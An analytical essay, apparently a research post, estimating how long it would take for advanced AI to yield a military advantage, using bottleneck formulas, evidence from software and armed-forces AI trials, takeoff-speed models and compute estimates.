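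In testing, simulations could replace some trials and show which remaining trials would be most informative. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that only physical facilities such as wind tunnels and test ranges can confirm which ideas work. Some faults appear only in combat, and an army at peace has no combat reports to reveal them. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, had poor range and performed badly at altitude until pilots' reports led engineers to install a different engine.

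In production, AI could plan the work, find suppliers and complete the paperwork. Somebody would still have to make the tooling, obtain the materials and assemble the weapons. During training and reorganisation, AI could write courses, run simulated battles and draft new tactics, but crews would still need practice, and commanders might want to see a system succeed many times before they trusted it.

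Legal requirements can delay any stage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a civilian example. US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI could have analysed the results in minutes, but the notice period would still have applied.

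### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much time AI would save:

new lag = L × [(1 − s) + s/k]

Here s is the share of the lag that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. The calculation is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose AI speeds up half of the 20-year route tenfold. The new lag would be 20 × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 11 years. The table shows a hypothetical division of the work, in years.

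| Stage | Original time | Part AI speeds up | Part it does not | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation or design | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Testing | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Production | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Training and reorganisation | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Speeding up that half cannot bring the lag below ten years, because the other half still takes ten. Better AI would therefore shorten the route further mainly by taking on more kinds of work. The next table gives the new lag for different values of s and k.

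| Share AI speeds up (s) | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 75% | 12.5 years | 6.5 years | 5.2 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |

An AI that worked 100 times as fast on the same tasks would cut less than a year from the 11 years, while one that worked only ten times as fast but could do three-quarters of the work would cut four and a half years.

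The formula assumes that each piece of work waits for the one before it. If engineers write a drone's software while a factory builds its airframe, and the airframe takes longer, faster programming does not make the drone ready sooner. A forecaster should therefore count only the work that determines when the project finishes.

A shorter lag can also shorten the leader's advantage. In the earlier example, State X was six months ahead in AI and State Y took 20 percent longer over every stage, which gave X a 4.5-year advantage on the new-weapons route. If AI cuts X's lag to 11 years and Y's to 13.2, X's advantage begins nine years sooner but lasts only 2.7 years.

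### If AI also runs the factories

In the example, physical production takes five of the ten years that AI leaves untouched. If AI-run factories made production five times as fast, it would take one year and the whole route would take seven. If production were instant, the route would still take six years, mainly because of live tests and exercises.

AI would have to shorten those stages as well to bring the lag much lower. Robots might run many tests at once, and a force made up mostly of machines would need less training. If the slow half became five times as fast, L would be 20 × (0.5/5 + 0.5/10) = 3 years, roughly the lag that Aschenbrenner expects if a country has to build its new weapons. Someone who agrees with him about the speed of AI research could therefore still expect a lag of ten years or more because they doubt that AI would speed up physical work.

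Building the AI-run factories would also take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for a power plant or high-tech factory at one to three years, excluding permits, and note that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in ten months. In the example, design and testing take about three years even with AI's help, so the army could build the factories during that time. This would work only if capable robots already existed in large numbers, and production of robotic arms has been doubling about every eight years. The factories would also have to be flexible enough to make a weapon whose design was not final when they were built.

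Lavelle recommends preparing before AGI arrives. He wants the Pentagon to build production capacity for drones, robotic ground vehicles and unmanned ships now, although their software is imperfect, so that the hardware is ready when the software improves. To keep factories busy, the Pentagon would order large numbers of cheap, short-lived weapons with money it now spends maintaining older equipment. He also recommends more laboratories and test ranges, and satellite links that could send data from every patrol or flight back to AI designers.

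If this preparation removed three of the five slow years of production, the lag in the example would fall from 11 years to eight without any AI-run factories. To address the risk of preparing for the wrong weapons, Lavelle proposes plants that can switch quickly between designs. These would help with a new kind of drone, but perhaps not with a weapon that needed an unfamiliar material.

### A century of progress in a decade

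MacAskill and Moorhouse make one of the most detailed arguments for a large speed-up. They think that once AI can match human researchers, the world will more likely than not make a century's worth of technological progress within ten years.

They estimate that this would take about a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade. A tenfold rise would not be enough, because new ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, or by roughly half in a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. If research required only thinking, this would produce more than 300 years of progress.

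They accept that research also needs equipment and experiments, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario still provides a thousand times as much. They expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations, while people, and later robots, ran many others in parallel.

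The conclusion is less secure if experiments have to be done one after another. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a model in which additional researchers quickly become less useful for this reason. The ten million-fold increase then raises the rate of technological progress from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, or about 13 times the original rate. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold increase in that rate, and the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They concede that the case then "no longer seems clear". They also allow for a delay of a few years before the extra research effort produces new technology.

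They expect progress to be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. This barely weakens their argument, because average progress can be fast even if some fields hardly move. Uneven progress matters more for weapons, which usually need several technologies at once. If AI produced 50 years' worth of progress in missile guidance but only five in missile engines, an army that wanted much greater range would have to wait for the engines. Weapons that consist mostly of software would arrive much sooner.

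A long lag would not protect equipment meant to last for decades. In the thought experiment by Pruet and colleagues, undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030. If a rival made the crucial discovery in 2032 and needed 11 years to turn it into a working network of sensors, the Columbia-class submarines would become vulnerable in 2043. The US Navy plans to use them until late in the century.

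The Navy could not respond quickly with new hardware. It formally began building the first Columbia submarine in 2020 and originally expected it in 2027. UA.News' *Pentagon says delivery of first Columbia submarine in 2028 is achievable* reports that labour shortages and supply problems had delayed the boat, and that in November 2026 the admiral in charge of submarine programmes called delivery in 2028 difficult but achievable. Generous and colleagues point out that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take about ten years. They think preparing several different ways to retaliate would be safer than continuing to modify the existing forces.

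### Evidence from software companies

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

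The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. He and colleagues then compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months, and attributed a 1.46-fold rise to AI. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. The basic model gave an average effect of 42 percent, but two methods that allow for staggered adoption gave only about 14 and 18 percent. He and colleagues think those two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

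Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company relied more on automated review, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but it is only a rough measure of quality. AI-written code can also take longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8 percent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

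Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what each did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from automatic code completion to agents that work by themselves.

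| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The increase gets smaller as the work gets closer to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the continued need for people to review, combine and release the code. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use did not.

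The bottleneck formula can produce a similar result. If programming takes a quarter of the time needed for a release and becomes 17 times as fast, a team can make about 30 percent more releases in the same time. The comparison is rough, because counting lines of code overstates the gain if AI writes longer programs than necessary.

The general pattern probably applies to armed forces better than the exact percentages do. Armed forces also have reviewers and approvals, and much of their software is old. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI adoption raised output by 44 percent in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, which a secure military network might not allow. Mistakes in military hardware also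 take longer to fix, since a programmer can undo a bad change in minutes but an army can't repair or replace a thousand faulty missiles that quickly.

The output figures from both studies measure how much people produce, not how long each product takes from start to finish. A company could release 30 percent more software by working on more projects at once, without finishing any of them sooner. The figures are therefore only indirect evidence about L.

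They may also understate what AGI could do, because the tools in these studies were far less capable than an AI that could do nearly any job on a computer. Demirer and colleagues find that each generation of tools took over work closer to the finished product, and think the bottlenecks could ease as AI improves, which would raise s in the formula. But their evidence comes from software, where AI is most advanced, and they warn that the numbers may not apply to other fields.

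### Evidence from armed forces

Military trials have measured large time savings in staff work. In 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH-2, an experiment in which software and human teams matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than people, though some of the plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

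Checking the plans could use up most of the time saved. If an officer needed two minutes for each plan, reviewing all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human team took to write its three. The officer could stop at the first good one, so the time saved depends on how often the software's plans are good.

The next experiment, DASH-3, suggests that reliability can improve quickly. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were workable. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. If those results held in combat, the software's plans might need less thorough checking than people's. But the Air Force ran the trial and reported the results itself, and faster battle planning would only slightly shorten the years needed to field a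 new weapon.

Shipbuilding is a closer test. In December 2025 the Navy announced a $448 million investment in Ship OS, which uses Palantir software to manage submarine construction. In a pilot project, the software cut one builder's submarine schedule planning from 160 hours to under ten minutes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). At one naval shipyard, material reviews took less than an hour instead of weeks.

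The first of these tasks became almost a thousand times as fast. But it had taken only 160 hours, or four weeks of work for one person, compared with about eight years to build the first Columbia submarine. A better schedule could save more than the planning time if it kept workers from waiting for parts. The Navy's goals for production are far more modest than its results for planning. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that payments to Palantir depend heavily on results, and that officials gave the example of delivering a particular valve in ten months instead of 12. That would be only 1.2 times as fast.

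Recent improvements in submarine maintenance also had physical causes. Delays fell from about 1,400 days in fiscal 2025 to 780 in fiscal 2026, according to a Navy briefing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026). The admiral who gave the briefing credited much of the improvement to several years of investment in spare parts. AI might have helped the Navy decide which parts to buy, but manufacturers still had to make them.

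These cases are good evidence that AI can speed up particular tasks enormously. But none of them covers the whole process from designing a weapon to training a unit to use it, so they are weak evidence of how much of the total lag those tasks account for.

### How AI could lengthen the lag

AI could slow parts of the process by overloading the people and facilities at later stages. Suppose a test range can handle 10 prototypes a year, and AI designers start sending it 50 a year. After one year, 40 prototypes are waiting, and a new one would wait four years. The army could avoid this by testing only the most promising designs, but it would need a reliable way to choose them.

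Officials could face a similar overload. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare technology advancing ten times faster to a world that changes at its usual pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help officials understand their choices, but a government that insisted on human approval would still have to limit how many decisions it made or examine each one less carefully.

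Accidents could cause longer delays. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI agents to cause what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Perrow argued that such failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee every way small faults might combine. Jackson argues that countries which adopt AI later but handle its failures better could overtake the early adopters. He cites a 2026 survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five reported having mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents.

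Suppose X puts AI in charge of military supplies after two years. A year later the system sends ammunition to the wrong bases during a crisis, and X suspends it for three years. Y tests its system for longer and fields it after four and a half years. Y then has the advantage for a year and a half, although X fielded first. If X's commanders stop trusting AI in general, the accident could also delay unrelated systems. Jackson's argument rests on scenarios, so it does not show how often this would happen, but it is a good reason not to treat the time saved by skipping tests as a pure gain.

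Rapid progress could also make weapons outdated before factories finish building them. Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as an attempt to synchronise two clocks, one for weapons programmes and one for science. If science speeds up and production does not, the army has to accept an old design or start again.

On the 11-year route, design and testing take about three years. If the army abandons a weapon two years into production because a rival has learned to defeat it, those five years are lost and the lag grows to 16 years. If this happens again, the lag reaches 21 years, longer than the original route without AI. The army could reduce this risk by buying simpler equipment and updating its software, as with drones in Ukraine, though an update would not help if the rival could detect the airframe itself.

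## How takeoff speed changes the answer

Manufacturing and military training could delay new weapons however fast AI research went. But a fast takeoff would still change the date of a shift in military power, because it shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence and makes a lead of a few months matter more.

A faster takeoff shortens the wait between AGI and a shift in military power because the length of takeoff is added to the time needed to field new weapons. If AGI arrives in 2032 and the leader needs four years after superintelligence to field those weapons, the military date is 2037 with a one-year takeoff and 2044 with an eight-year takeoff. Counted from AGI, L is five years in the first case and 12 in the second, even though fielding the weapons takes four years in both.

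### What a six-month lead is worth

When progress speeds up, the leader gets further ahead in the same number of months:

capability lead = calendar lead × speed of progress

Speed here is a multiple of the ordinary pace of research, before AI took it over. At ten times that pace, a state that is six months ahead has a lead equal to five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

Five years is still far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq in 1991, which Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. A six-month lead would equal 20 years only if progress ran at 40 times the ordinary pace. The speed may also differ between fields. If AI research runs ten times as fast but missile design only three times, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress in AI and 18 months in missiles.

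The larger lead may not last long. In the table below, each country's takeoff lasts one year, during which progress is ten times as fast as usual. State Y's takeoff begins six months after State X's. The figures are years of ordinary progress, counted from X's level in January 2032.

| Date | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2032 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| July 2032 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| January 2033 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
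| July 2033 | 10.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

X's five-year lead is only in designs, and it lasts only six months. If both states take three years to turn a design into equipped and trained units, X fields its January 2033 designs in January 2036, and Y fields equally good ones that July. X therefore has six months to use its advantage. If X takes six months longer than Y over testing and training, it has no advantage. The gap between the armies would last longer if progress stayed at ten times the ordinary pace for many years, but both states would then have to replace their equipment constantly to keep up with their laboratories' new designs.

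### Kokotajlo's argument

The multiplication works only if the follower stays six months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, once argued that a leader had a good chance of keeping such a lead.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed a fairly gradual takeoff, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. In his view, for example, Germany in 1939 could have beaten every army of 1910 combined. A three-year lead would therefore be enough if progress were ten times faster, and about four months if it were a hundred times faster. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of takeoff at 30 percent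 or more.

He expected the lead to last because leaks and spying would still run at roughly human speed. A spy who now needs two years to win the trust of a laboratory's staff would need about as long when research was moving ten times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. The leader could also use everything its rivals published while keeping its own discoveries secret.

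The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because armies depend on supplies as well as technology. A German army sent back to 1910 might have run out of fuel before it conquered anyone. The United States had decades of technological advantage over the Taliban and still did not get the political result it wanted.

Spying might speed up too. A thief who copies a finished model gets months of research in one file. If Y stole X's latest model and had it running two months later, X's lead would fall from six months to two, or from five years of ordinary progress to 20 months. But once AI did most of the research, fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

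Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that rely on their own discoveries to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, so the distance between them grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

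Suppose X has 50 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year, which puts it six months ahead of Y. Public research then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year. If X still has only 50 secrets, Y is 18 days behind. The faster pace hasn't increased X's lead, which still equals six months of progress at the old rate. To stay six months ahead, X would need 500 secrets.

A six-month lead grows into a five-year lead only if rivals are excluded from most of the acceleration. An intelligence explosion inside one company's data centres would exclude them, but a general boom in which every country used similar models would not.

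Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument but still thinks that faster progress shortens the lead a state needs. He also guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast of a gradual takeoff Kokotajlo was using, doubted that a company would. But Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

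### Whether AI research could speed itself up

A software intelligence explosion is one driven entirely by better AI software, without more chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that such an explosion was plausible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) then estimated its size. The paper's model starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

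The result depends heavily on r, the returns to research. Better software can do more research, but improvements also get harder to find. If r is above 1, the extra research outweighs the difficulty, and each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. (A positive λx in Sytsma's growth model represents a similar feedback.) In symbols:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

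The value of p is lower if researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. If p is 0.5, for illustration, each doubling is about 6 percent shorter than the last when r is 1.2, 16 percent shorter when r is 2, and 68 percent longer when r is 0.4.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They expect software to improve about eight times as fast as in 2020–2024 once AI takes over the research, with a range of 2 to 32 times. They assume software will reach its limits after another 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress. Simulations with values drawn from these ranges gave the following probabilities.

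| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

By this estimate, progress has only about a one-in-five chance of staying at ten times the ordinary pace for a year. At that pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. At three times the ordinary pace, which is more likely, the same lead equals 18 months. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It makes one cautious assumption, that the company gets no more computing power during the explosion.

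Davidson and Houlden may be too optimistic about experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so James Bradbury's objection to Aschenbrenner applies here too. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If thinking and computing power matter equally, a hundredfold rise in research labour with the same chips raises research output tenfold (the square root of 100). If every idea needs a fixed amount of computing power, output doesn't rise at all.

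Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill co-wrote both papers, so he is partly judging his own work.

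### The evidence in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback from AI capability to AI research must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They find that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

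The threshold comes from a rough calculation. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each been tripling every year, so a given percentage rise in effort has produced the same rise in efficiency. The index gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort.

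Actual gains appear to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so that is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

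But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

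AI companies have also published their own measurements. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI but has not reached full self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

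These figures are good evidence that AI is doing more of the research, but weaker evidence that better models are arriving sooner. OpenAI's figure measures the company's inputs and may have started from a very low level. The studies of software companies found that a large rise in code produced a much smaller rise in finished products.

AI might also speed up research only for a while. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect AI agents to do well where they can test ideas cheaply, such as in writing better prompts. They expect less progress in pre-training, the long first stage of training a model, because testing a change there is slow and expensive. Some of the easy gains also have a limit. If a program already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

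This unevenness could affect which military uses come first. Cunningham and colleagues think that a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. A state might then gain a large lead in cyber operations but hardly any in designing ships or planning a campaign.

A rival could easily misjudge whether AI improvements had begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. A government that watched only test scores might therefore react too late, or panic for no reason.

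### Three speeds compared

Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that AI 2027 fits ten years of AI progress into the 13 months between AI that can outdo any human programmer and superintelligence. The table below assumes that superintelligence is ten years of ordinary progress beyond AGI, and that a rival takes six months to realise that takeoff has begun.

| Takeoff | AGI to superintelligence | Value of a six-month lead | Time left for rivals to react | Military route likely to matter first |
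|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (ordinary pace) | 10 years | 6 months | 9.5 years | Upgrades to existing forces |
| Medium (3 times as fast) | 3.3 years | 18 months | 2.8 years | Software, then upgrades |
| Fast (10 times as fast) | 1 year | 5 years | 6 months | Software only |

The armed forces would get new software before new equipment at any takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, though, rivals would have years to repair their networks and adopt similar software, so a lasting advantage would more likely come from better equipment.

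Rivals may get more warning than the table suggests, because AI will probably take over many jobs before it can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. In that model, a rival that responded at the 20 percent mark would have up to about four years before AI became significantly superhuman, instead of a year at most if it waited until AI could do every job.

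A very fast takeoff could leave the leader waiting longer for its weapons after it has superintelligence. Suppose the factories and weapons take until six years after AGI to build, however fast the research goes. The leader would then wait one year after superintelligence if takeoff lasts five years, but five years if takeoff lasts one.

Superintelligence would probably speed up the building work too. But even if it cut the six years to four, the leader would have superintelligence for three years while most of its army's equipment was still old. If research moved at ten times the ordinary pace, a drone that took two years to reach the troops would be 20 years of ordinary progress behind the laboratory's latest design.

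During those years the leader could attack through computer networks or put better software on drones it already had. If neither was enough, it would have to wait for the weapons, and a rival six months behind would probably have its own superintelligence long before they were ready. A fast takeoff therefore makes the military date depend even more on whether a cyberattack is enough. Fast AI research could also bring AGI forward, so an early A may go with a short L.

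### What a pause would do

A pause in AI research before AGI postpones A. A pause between AGI and superintelligence lengthens L, if L is measured from AGI. The effect on the balance of power depends on who pauses.

If only the leader pauses, it uses up its lead. Suppose X is six months ahead of Y and AI is progressing at ten times the ordinary pace, so X's lead equals five years of ordinary progress. If X pauses for four months to make its AI safe, its lead falls to two months, which equals 20 months of ordinary progress. If it pauses for seven months, Y overtakes it. Yet a pause may be most necessary in a fast takeoff. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of AI would be highest under the very rapid progress that a decisive advantage requires.

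If both states pause research for the same length of time, X keeps its six-month lead, but factories can keep producing drones and crews can train with the models they already have. In the example with six years of building work, suppose both sides stop research for three years after AGI and takeoff then lasts one year. Superintelligence arrives four years after AGI instead of one. An advantage based on hardware might still arrive six years after AGI, unless designing the weapons required superintelligence. An advantage based on hacking would come three years later, and might not come at all, because the rival would have three more years to repair its networks.

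Each state would need to know that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. This may be too hopeful if superintelligence grows out of the coding tools that companies already sell. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed AI 2040, a plan he and others wrote for delaying superintelligence. Under the plan, the United States and China would be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither felt it had to race.

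Research could also slow without any agreement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such cancellations slowed research in the United States but not in China, they would reduce an American lead, as a pause by the United States alone would.

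## Whether there would be enough computing power to use it

A finished AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, but each copy needs chips to run. A state could reach AGI first and still have too few chips to use it in its laboratories, headquarters and factories at once. Inference compute, the computing power for running trained models, therefore limits how much military work AGI could do in its first years.

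### Counting copies

Models read and write in tokens (word fragments), and a simple formula estimates how many copies can work at the same time:

copies = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

The first bracket is the amount of useful calculation all the chips do each second, where utilisation is the share of their top speed they reach in practice. The second bracket is the amount one copy needs each second. The two cases below use the same million chips.

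| Input | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million | 1 million |
| Operations per second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 3% |
| Operations per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Tokens per second, per copy | 50 | 100 |
| Copies | 30 million | 150,000 |

In the favourable case, the chips do 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second and each copy needs 10¹³, so they can run 30 million copies. In the other case, utilisation is a tenth as high, the model is ten times larger and each copy runs twice as fast, so the chips can run only 150,000 copies, 200 times fewer.

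A leading company could realistically have that many chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its computing power that year to serve users.

The favourable case also assumes a realistic model. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, and leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens a second in May 2026. But the case's 30 percent utilisation is the top of Epoch AI's range. At 5 percent, the bottom of the range, the million chips would run five million copies.

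A utilisation of 3 percent is lower than Epoch AI expects, but the larger model is quite plausible. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the best models of early 2027 will need about 100 times as many operations per token as the model in the favourable case, before better methods shrink them.

### Why long tasks need more chips

Utilisation is often low because chips wait for data. To generate each token, they must fetch the model from memory, along with a record of everything the copy has processed so far. This takes longer the more the copy has processed.

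Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for 3.4 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. The last column below divides the total among the 48,000 racks that hold the chips, 72 to a rack, and assumes each copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second.

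| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per second, all chips | Copies per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | About 8,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | About 2,500 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | About 200 |

Answering a soldier's question about a regulation is like the first row, while planning a campaign with hundreds of pages of orders and intelligence in the agent's context is like the last. A headquarters might therefore need 40 times as many chips to run the same number of copies for planning as for answering such questions.

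Faster copies also need more computing power for each token. AI 2027 calculates that a thousand specialised chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies would each be 30 times quicker, but together they would produce only about 7 percent as much. A cyber unit that had to respond to an attack within seconds might accept that, but a weapons laboratory probably would not.

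### From copies to workers

A copy may do more or less work than one person. At 50 tokens a second, it writes 180,000 tokens an hour. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so on such tasks one copy would do between 0.18 and 1.8 hours of human work each hour.

Epoch AI used this comparison and another, based on how fast people think, to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match in 2025. Its central estimate was seven million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing the same computing power by that of a human brain gave 100,000.

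Other estimates start from different sets of chips. In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can already do. A comment on *Counting AGIs* quotes a 2022 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. His estimate is based on the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI.

| Estimate | Computing power | Result |
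|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from tokens | 480,000 H100s' worth, OpenAI's share for running models in 2025 | 7 million workers (90% range: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same | About 100,000 workers |
| Milkweed | 4 million H100s' worth, Nvidia's installed total at the end of 2024 | 8 million workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of the leading company's computing power in 2027 | 300,000 to 600,000 copies, at 230 to 430 tokens a second |
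| Karnofsky | Whatever trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year |

None of these settles how many workers the first AGI would provide. It might reach human level only by thinking at great length about each problem. If it needed 100 times as many tokens per task as Epoch AI assumed, the estimate of seven million workers would fall to 70,000.

### Competition for the chips

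A defence ministry would have to share the supply of computing power with civilian customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, and that the five leading developers probably used less than half of that capacity. The capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, but demand, by rough measures, is growing about tenfold. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May.

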